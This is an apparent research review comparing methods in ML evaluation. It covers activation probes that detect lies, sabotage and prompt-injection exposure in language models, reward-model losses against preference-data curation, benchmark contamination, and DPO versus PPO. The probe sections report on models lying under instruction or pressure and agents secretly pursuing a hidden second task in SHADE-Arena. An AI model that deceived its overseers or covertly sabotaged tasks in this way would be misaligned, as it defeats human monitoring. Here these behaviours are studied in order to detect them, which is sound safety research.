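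Training on negated statements didn't remove every shortcut. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) started from a logistic regression trained on both affirmative and negated statements, then changed its design and training data step by step. Their main test had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. A second version put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal the label. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROC, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

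| Probe | Character answers | Same prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, read at the statement's last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Added examples where truth conflicts with an instruction | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the characters came from reading a different token, which is a design choice. The new examples added about 0.08 more on the characters and accounted for nearly all of the gain on the compliance test. The perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because the new examples also paired an instruction to answer wrongly with a label that followed the facts. The improvement on the characters is better evidence that the new data helped, because the probe never trained on characters.

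### Sparse autoencoder probes against tuned baselines

SAE features often match recognisable concepts, so a probe built on them might need fewer examples or pick up fewer spurious cues. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, with ten hyperparameter settings each.

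For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were available. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones.

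Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens, the win rate rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only one token. Adding baselines that took a learned weighted average over tokens reduced the rate to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from using more of the text, which doesn't require an SAE.

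The SAE probes had one clear success. On sentences that a grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled, a single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did.

Moustafa and colleagues also found little difference between raw activations and SAE features on deception. Averaged over their four tests, logistic regression on Gemma 2 27B scored 0.50 with raw activations and 0.48 with SAE features, but both scores are at chance level, so the comparison is weak. The problem may be how SAEs compute their features rather than sparse features themselves. In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), even SAEs trained with full supervision couldn't reconstruct a new combination of familiar concepts, while sparse coding could, because it solves for the features of each input separately.

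### Training examples for deception probes

Researchers often train deception probes using instructed dishonesty. They place the same factual statement after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to be deceptive, then train a logistic regression to distinguish the two cases. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

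Those shares depend on how widely Natarajan and colleagues varied each ingredient. They wrote 57 new prompt pairs, seven of them controls about non-deceptive behaviour, but tried only three layers on Gemma. Every probe was a logistic regression, so architecture couldn't account for any share. More tellingly, such a probe scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets when it was trained on examples from the same dataset. With the standard prompt pair, the average was 0.689. The activations contained information that a linear probe could use, so the shortfall came from the mismatch between training and test examples.

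Moustafa and colleagues varied both the probe and the data. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples involving fabricated claims and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1. Five probe designs, including the two-direction truth probe, averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. A logistic regression on the activations after a follow-up question averaged 0.41 with the same training data and 0.93 when trained on half of each test set. Changing the design therefore moved the average by up to 0.07, while changing the data moved it by 0.52.

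Some of the failures may come from the tests, because their labels can be wrong about what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports noisy labels in a setting where models lie under pressure from harmful requests, and two of those four tests came from that setting.

A weakness of instructed lies is that the instruction itself can reveal the label. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes on their characters. One probe, trained on lies that a system prompt had requested, fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Another, whose honest and dishonest training answers shared a prompt, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. However, the eight probes also read different tokens, and some of those trained on instructed lies lost only about 0.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

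It seems to matter less whether the monitored model wrote the training text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. For most of the models they probed, all of the training text came from other models or existing datasets. The probes still detected sabotage in transcripts the monitored models produced themselves, with an AUROC of up to 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a second task. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't train a matching probe on each model's own lies, so it is unknown how much using other models' text reduces performance. They also relied on instructed and staged lies, since models rarely deceive spontaneously, so the value of spontaneous examples is also unknown.

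*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled answer. Monitors recovered most of their performance from activations that the same model produced in other runs with similar visible text. Using the original activations improved performance modestly but consistently.

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the amount of data as well as the architecture. Performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. The four architectures ranged from averaged linear probes to a small transformer, and their scores were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models.

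Other concepts need far less data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many examples a fixed probe design needed to get half of the achievable gain. The median was 22 for recognising high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for whether a reply follows instructions. For any single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed about 7 to 11 examples. The medians differed because instruction-following examples transferred less well between kinds of conversation. Examples of other kinds supplied about two thirds of the gain for instruction following, compared with 95% for high-stakes situations, so the instruction probe needed examples of every kind.

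This doesn't fully explain why the sabotage probes were still improving at 153,000 examples, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 28 families of data at every dataset size. Perhaps long agent transcripts are so unlike any of those families that even small improvements in the probe still help.

### When the architecture matters

Hollinsworth and colleagues found one large exception to the near-tie between architectures. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the two probes that combined information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for the averaged neural networks.

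More complex probes can also perform worse than simpler ones. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), single-layer linear probes averaged 0.964 at detecting malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, while one type of neural network averaged 0.897. But every probe was trained with the same learning rate for ten passes through the data, which may have suited the linear probes better.

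The clearest case for architecture comes from long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in as much as a million tokens of code. A probe that averages over tokens dilutes the signal, since a 100-token request in a million-token prompt makes up 0.01% of the average. Attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights, ran into trouble as well. Their alternative computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

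$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. A harmful passage now keeps its full score however much harmless text surrounds it. The experiment is nearly a crossed design. The table shows the share of long-input attacks each probe missed, with false alarms on harmless long inputs in brackets.

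| | Short training inputs | Long inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 87.88% (0.0%) | 1.34% (1.17%) |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% (1.23%) | Not reported |

Either change fixes most of the problem by itself, so dividing the roughly 85 points between them makes little sense. A developer who already has either long training inputs or the new pooling would gain little on this measure by adding the other. Kramár and colleagues preferred to change the pooling because training on long inputs took 22 times the resources.

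## Do better reward models come from new losses or from better preference data?

Current evidence suggests that better reward models come mostly from better preference data. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses. When trained on the same pairs, the better alternatives usually score within about a point of it. Changing the pairs while keeping the loss has changed scores by five points or more. The evidence is less clear for language models trained with these reward models.

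The usual test is *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts across four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, averaged over the categories, so random guessing scores 50. With that many pairs, a score near 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

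A regression reward model is trained to predict a rating by minimising squared error, whereas a Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of responses labelled with which is better. Public datasets had one kind of label or the other, so comparisons between the two losses were also comparisons between datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales, then chose the better of the two and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which annotators' opinions were scattered or evenly split, which left 7,118 pairs.

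They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. If $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $m$ is the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), these are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss requires a wider reward gap when the preference is stronger, so it can be high even when the model ranks the two responses correctly. With a reward gap of $\Delta = 1$ and a preference strength of $m = 3$, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss and 0.31 for the regular loss. The table gives RewardBench scores for models built on Llama 3.1 70B. In the last column, the model had already been trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

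| Loss | Trained from the chat model | Trained after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best Bradley-Terry and regression models scored within 0.3 points of each other. Regular Bradley-Terry scored 1.5 points below regression, but it ignores how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other, so it had less information to learn from. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two approaches matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

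Even the 1.2-point difference between the regular and scaled losses could be attributed to a change in the data. Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying a pair's loss by three does almost the same thing as putting three copies of that pair in the training set.

Their top score in the table needed both the new preference labels and the scaled loss. Training that started from the regression model, which scored 93.0, reached 93.7 with this combination. It reached only 92.9 with the scaled loss and pairs derived from the old ratings, and 92.7 with the regular loss and the new labels. Filtering mattered about as much. Keeping the pairs on which annotators' opinions varied widely lowered the score by 1.0 point, and averaging every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it by another 0.4.

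These gaps are small for a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues searched the same three learning rates for every model, which is fair, but they chose checkpoints by RewardBench score, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Three datasets and eight losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report a much larger data effect in *Skywork-Reward*. They pooled seven public sources into 378,000 pairs, then cut these to about 80,000, mainly by keeping synthetic pairs that an existing reward model scored highly and by favouring maths and code. For comparison, they also trained on an older public mixture of 700,000 pairs. Every model in the table uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

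| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000, older mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000, new sources | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000, filtered | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The new data raised the 27B model's score by 5.7 points. Most of the gain came from choosing different sources, and filtering them added 1.2 points.

Liu and colleagues then kept the 80,000 pairs and tried seven other losses on the 27B model. None beat the regular loss. Five scored between 92.9 and 93.7, one that fixes the size of the gap scored 92.3, and cross-entropy, which judges each response separately, scored 87.6. A poor choice of loss can evidently lower scores as much as poor data. Liu and colleagues don't describe tuning the learning rate separately for each loss, so some of the alternatives might do better with a different one.

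The 5.7 points also depend on what RewardBench measures. The hard chat score rose from 71.7 to 91.4, which accounts for 4.9 of those points. GPT-4 produced some of the labels in both that category and the Skywork data. Wang and colleagues compared the Skywork 27B model with their own best model and found it at most 2.2 points ahead on the subsets with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points ahead on those with GPT-4 labels. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a closer match to GPT-4's labels. This can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also labelled more than half of the older mixture.

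### Did overlap with the benchmark inflate the scores?

The Skywork training data contained prompts from RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on the benchmark, described the problem online as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script searched for runs of 7 to 13 words that appeared in both sets of prompts. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them about maths or code. Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B generated from an empty chat template. Lambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model was reproducing them.

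Retraining without the overlapping data gave no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. In reasoning, where most of the overlap was, the 27B model rose from 96.1 to 98.1. Removing every remaining match changed almost nothing. However, the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the comparison could hide a small inflation. A RewardBench maintainer also told Wang and colleagues about 42 overlapping prompts in their data. Removing them lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, which is within the noise.

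The older mixture had even more overlap, matching 800 RewardBench prompts, but it produced the lowest scores. The overlap probably didn't help because only the prompts matched, and having seen a prompt doesn't show a reward model which of two new responses is better.

Selecting data by benchmark score is probably a greater risk. Liu and colleagues continued filtering and reached 96.8 with the 27B model, but they did not release that version because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected a better reward or overfitting, and they wanted to test it in reinforcement learning.

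### Curation at a larger scale

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators labelled a small set, using search engines and language models to check facts. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found where it still made mistakes, and concentrated the next round on similar pairs. Finally, two reward models filtered the millions of remaining pairs.

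The training loss was still standard Bradley-Terry. The resulting 8B Llama model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Curation improved scores in tests on an early version of the dataset. After eight rounds, a model trained on the uncurated pairs scored 72.2, compared with 74.2 for automatic filtering without human guidance and 79.0 for human-guided filtering. Adding back rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the 79.0 to 83.0. In a separate test, human labels improved a starting model by only 0.4 points when annotators saw just the conversation and the two responses, but by 3.2 points when annotators followed the full checking procedure.

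Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets, using the same recipe. Their average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4. Pooling all the datasets gave 68.9, slightly less than the best one alone.

Liu and colleagues' evidence on losses is weaker. Several teams had modified the 2024 Skywork models, and one 27B variant that uses quantile regression scored 94.4 on RewardBench, just above the original's 94.3. Across all seven benchmarks, however, it averaged 65.0 and the original 71.2. Another variant, LDL-Reward, scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 71.0, almost the same as the original. Liu and colleagues accept that this result may not hold beyond the Gemma models. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about leaderboards, and so is their finding that 16 of the top 20 RewardBench models shared a base model or had very similar training data. A model with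 a new loss may rank near the top because it builds on the older Skywork data.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, who led the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, questioned the new scores. Some questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, which shouldn't affect which response is correct. An experimental Skywork model trained on the full 40 million pairs fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. The main 26-million-pair model fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, and the other Skywork models he tested fell by a similar amount. The test used only 154 questions, and Wang said it pointed to possible but not definite overfitting. He couldn't check further because Skywork hadn't released the data. Liu and colleagues later reported that a stricter search for overlap, covering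 responses as well as prompts, found no further contamination. On this evidence, the 40-million-pair model's score looks doubtful, but the main model's lead seems too large for one formatting quirk to explain.

### Arguments against the Bradley-Terry loss

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinary classification, in which a model predicts whether each response won its comparison. The classifiers generally did better on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets over five random seeds. This is evidence for a different objective, but it conflicts with the Skywork result, where a loss of the same kind finished last.

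A property of the Bradley-Terry loss may help explain the conflict. As *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, adding any amount $f(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged, because $f(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A classification loss instead pushes the score of every winning response above zero and every losing one below, even when the loser for an easy prompt is better than the winner for a hard one. How much this harms the reward model should depend on how the pairs were made. The experiments also used different models and tests, so this explanation is a guess.

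The same work found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was especially clear when responses to the same prompt were too alike. This gain comes from how researchers pair the responses.

A much larger gain appears in *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for videos of robots. Replacing Bradley-Terry with a direct prediction of which video is better raised the rank correlation with the correct order from 0.325 to 0.655. The replacement also changed the architecture so that the network processed both videos together instead of scoring each one alone, so either the new loss or the new architecture could explain the gain.

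Other proposals generalise the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a model that gives each response a probability distribution over quality levels. The derivation shows that the new model is more flexible, but not that it learns more from the same pairs.

### Reward models that reason

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a preference label doesn't explain why a response won, and that a model that outputs only a number can't reason before it judges, so it may learn superficial patterns. Switching to a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, often changes the objective, the data and the computation per judgement at the same time.

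HelpSteer2-Preference held the base model and the responses fixed. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama to read both responses and name the winner, it scored 90.0 on RewardBench. When they trained it to write the annotators' reasons first, it scored 88.1. Scaled Bradley-Terry scored 92.7, so the generative objective did worse here and the explanations didn't help, although Wang and colleagues warn that about 6,600 free-form examples may be too few for a general conclusion.

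On reasoning tasks, however, generative reward models have beaten scoring models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites two studies that found this when both types were built on the same base model. In one, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to school maths problems. The generative model's picks were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the scoring model's. The base model can't explain this difference because it was the same for both, but the generative model also did more computation for each judgement.

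Extra computation can improve a judge's score without any retraining. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8 on JudgeBench with low reasoning effort and 86.2 with high. The model was the same both times, so neither the objective nor the data can explain the 11.4-point difference. The gain can be smaller, as with J1, an 8B reasoning judge whose score on a test of correctness rose from 59.2 to 61.9 with a majority vote over 32 attempts.

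Comparisons between the 2025 Skywork models and generative reward models can't separate the effect of data from that of the objective, because the models also differed in size and computation. The 8B Skywork model beat RM-R1, a reasoning model four times its size, by 92.8 to 79.1 on RM-Bench, a test that includes misleading differences in style. But the Skywork labels came partly from strong language models voting over repeated answers. Some of the apparent benefit of better data therefore comes from computation that Liu and colleagues did once, during labelling, so that the reward model needn't repeat it for every judgement.

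Reward models that write out their reasoning can still be trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats the written reasoning as a hidden variable and averages over it to get the probability of a preference, which goes into the usual likelihood. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses one model to write the reasoning and another to read it and score the responses, with a loss that reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses. An experimenter could use either design to train on the same pairs with and without reasoning while keeping the form of the loss fixed.

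### Does a higher benchmark score make a better trained model?

Better preference labels can improve a language model trained on them. When Wang and colleagues used their data for DPO, switching between the regular, margin and scaled losses changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by at most 0.7 points. Replacing the new preference labels with pairs derived from the old ratings lowered the win rate from 40.4% to 32.6%.

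The Skywork data also passed this test. Liu and colleagues used reward models from 2024 and 2025, both built on an 8B Llama model, to train the same two language models with reinforcement learning. Across four chat benchmarks, the Llama model averaged 40.9 with the newer reward model and 31.6 with the older one, while the Qwen model averaged 52.3 and 45.9. Both reward models used the same loss, so the data probably explains most of the gain. However, the reinforcement learning prompts came from the pool used to build the new data, which may have favoured the newer reward model.

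Benchmark scores alone are a much less reliable guide. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with mostly unpublished human prompts and, for most questions, four responses instead of two. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new test had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers.

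PPO gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 worked about equally well. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even if both came from the same base. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly with a language model from Tulu 3, a separate line of models trained from the same Llama base. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Some of the reward models that did badly had among the highest scores. Malik and colleagues advise applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

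Later work suggests that a benchmark is most useful when it closely matches the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained language models with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the language models' results, while accuracy on a test of cultural knowledge explained over 60%.

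The original RewardBench may be misleading for the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among these models, higher scores correlated with worse results after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's resistance to exploitation, for example through longer answers, mattered more than its RewardBench score.

Generative reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) trains the same language model separately with two that have similar benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

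*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes barely affect reinforcement learning, and some help it. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do usually made benchmark scores better predictors of training results, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

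## Does preference data matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO?

Preference data has usually mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO, although the best-known comparison overstates the gap between the two effects. PPO still performs slightly better when both methods train on the same preference pairs. Much of that advantage probably comes from training on responses the model has just generated, which DPO can also do.

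### One starting model and 14 datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the first broad attempt to separate the effects of the different parts of preference training. They started every run from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, after SFT, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. First they ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. Then they compared DPO with PPO on five of those datasets, using the same pairs for DPO training and for PPO's reward model.

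Under DPO, the overall average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On the same data, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. The 9.5-point range isn't directly comparable to PPO's lead, because it is the gap between the best and worst datasets, while the lead is an average. The starting model scored 56.8, so the worst dataset lowered the score by 5.3 points and the best raised it by 4.2, which is still six times PPO's average lead.

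The 0.7-point gap also combines larger differences that partly cancel. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Models trained on pairs built from the average of those four ratings scored 61.0, compared with 60.3 for pairs built from a single overall score. That 0.7-point difference is about as large as the gain from switching from DPO to PPO. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preference judgements matters more than the quality of the responses themselves.

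Increasing the reward model's size from 13B to 70B parameters raised maths scores by up to 5 points but had little effect on other tasks. Adding prompts to PPO training had the least effect.

These experiments can show interactions between data and algorithm only on the five datasets tested with both algorithms. Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model and the practice prompts only within PPO, and they never varied the starting model. Their results therefore don't show whether using the 70B reward model to relabel DPO's pairs would have helped DPO as much as the model helped PPO, or whether the ranking of the components would hold for a stronger starting model. PPO also differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a separate reward model and the source of its responses, so the 0.7-point difference reflects the combined effect of all three.

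### Zephyr and Notus

Argilla ran a smaller and cleaner test of the data by repeating Zephyr's recipe with new UltraFeedback pairs. The resulting model, Notus, is dated 1 December 2023 on Ollama, a site that distributes open models. Zephyr's developers had picked each preferred response by its overall score. Argilla noticed that some responses had the top score of 10 but a highly negative written critique, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. While work on a fix continued, it picked preferred responses by the average of their four separate ratings instead.

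About half of the preferred responses changed in a dataset with more than 40,000 prompts, but only 2,000 examples were bad, so most of the changes must have come from the new scoring rule and not from removing errors. Argilla said at the time that it didn't know whether corrected overall scores would work as well as the separate ratings. Ivison and colleagues later found a 0.7-point difference, which suggests a small edge for the separate ratings.

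Changing half of the preferred responses had a modest effect. The *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports that Notus scored 0.8 points higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval but slightly lower on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten (7.30 against 7.34). Notus averaged 52.89 over seven academic benchmarks, compared with Zephyr's 52.15. Without TruthfulQA, whose prompts had leaked into both models' training data, the averages are 52.6 for Notus and 51.3 for Zephyr, which nearly doubles the gain. These results are good evidence that relabelling can improve a model while the objective stays fixed, but poor evidence that the improvement is large.

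It isn't always clear what a better label would be. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to one label forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. Two careful labellers could make that choice differently.

### Which part of a preference pair matters?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They collected several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and sorted them into five tiers from best to worst. Then they trained the same 8B model on pairs drawn from different combinations of tiers. The last column shows the average score on a knowledge test (MMLU), an instruction-following test (IFEval), TruthfulQA and school maths problems (GSM8K).

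| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| DPO, low chosen, worst rejected | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| DPO, best chosen, high rejected | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| DPO, best chosen, worst rejected | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| SFT on the best responses only | 35.8 | 68.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst raised it by 2.9 points.

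A better chosen response is also further in quality from the rejected one, so the wider gap could explain part of the first effect. To test this, Pan and colleagues built pairs in which the chosen response improved while the gap stayed nearly the same, and the win rate rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two versions of the test. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap, the win rate rose by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

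Their theory starts from the distribution that DPO aims at. Suppose that for some prompt the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Given a pair $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}$$

DPO predicts odds of $\exp(s(y)-s(y'))$, where $s = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is its score. The loss is lowest when the predicted odds equal the real ones, which requires $s(y) = \log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y))$ plus a constant. Solving for the trained model gives

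$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula depends on a ratio, so it doesn't by itself favour the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues argue that two sets of rejected responses may differ only in text that rarely appears among the chosen ones. The ratio is then small for that text in both cases, so the trained model hardly changes. This seems right for very bad rejected responses, but less so for ones that resemble the chosen responses.

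In the last row of the table, SFT on the best responses, with no rejected responses, came within 0.7 points of DPO on AlpacaEval. DPO was 3.1 points ahead on the other four tests, mostly because of TruthfulQA, instruction following and MMLU. How much credit the preference objective deserves over SFT therefore depends heavily on the test.

Pan and colleagues' finding about chosen responses is largely compatible with Ivison and colleagues' finding that judgements matter more than responses, because better judgement can lead to better chosen responses. Suppose a prompt has four responses worth 4, 6, 7 and 9 points. A careless judge might mark the 6 as chosen, while a careful one would mark the 9, which improves the chosen response without anyone writing a better one. Argilla changed half of its chosen responses in this way, and the new HelpSteer2 annotations that improved DPO's results were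 also fresh judgements of existing responses.

If the quality of the chosen responses matters most, replacing all the responses with better ones should also help a lot, but Ivison and colleagues found that it mattered less. The choice of test may explain part of this disagreement. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, and GPT-4 also produced some of the labels behind the Skywork reward model that defined their tiers. On the other four tests, moving from low to best chosen responses gained 2.9 points instead of 10.7. An experiment that crossed strong and weak responses with careful and careless judges would settle the question.

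High-quality pairs aren't sufficient if they cover the wrong tasks. After comparing five datasets with the DPO training held fixed, Djuhera and colleagues built a better mixture from them. They used language models to label every pair for task, difficulty and prompt quality, then kept pairs with well-written prompts where a reward model scored the chosen response highly and above the rejected one. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, barely beat the best single dataset on Llama (54.16 against 53.96) and was worse at coding and instruction following. Adding 17,000 maths and code pairs raised the score to 55.36. Another 3,000 pairs, mostly requests for information and reasoning tasks with prompts of average quality, raised it to 56.04.

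The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tried. They chose what to add to the mixture after seeing which benchmarks lagged, and reported results on those same benchmarks, so the gain on unseen tasks may be smaller. Six of the eight models were not used to design the mixture, so the recipe is unlikely to suit only one model.

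### Fresh responses and PPO's advantage

PPO trains on freshly generated responses (on-policy training), while standard DPO trains on existing pairs (offline training). The source of the responses is part of data construction, even though fresh responses are usually used with PPO's loss.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training using the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, and changed only the source of the preference pairs. The offline version learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online version generated new pairs during training, which were judged by a preference model trained on the same fixed set, so the online version had no extra human information. It still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness,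 and generally did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Tuning can't explain this, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

Neither the greater variety of online responses nor the poor quality of the offline ones convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. Offline training did improve when the pairs contained responses similar to what the starting model would write. It also made models better at recognising the preferred response in a pair but worse at writing good responses, so learning to judge apparently doesn't transfer well to generating. The experiments used a simulated judge and models that weren't the strongest of their time.

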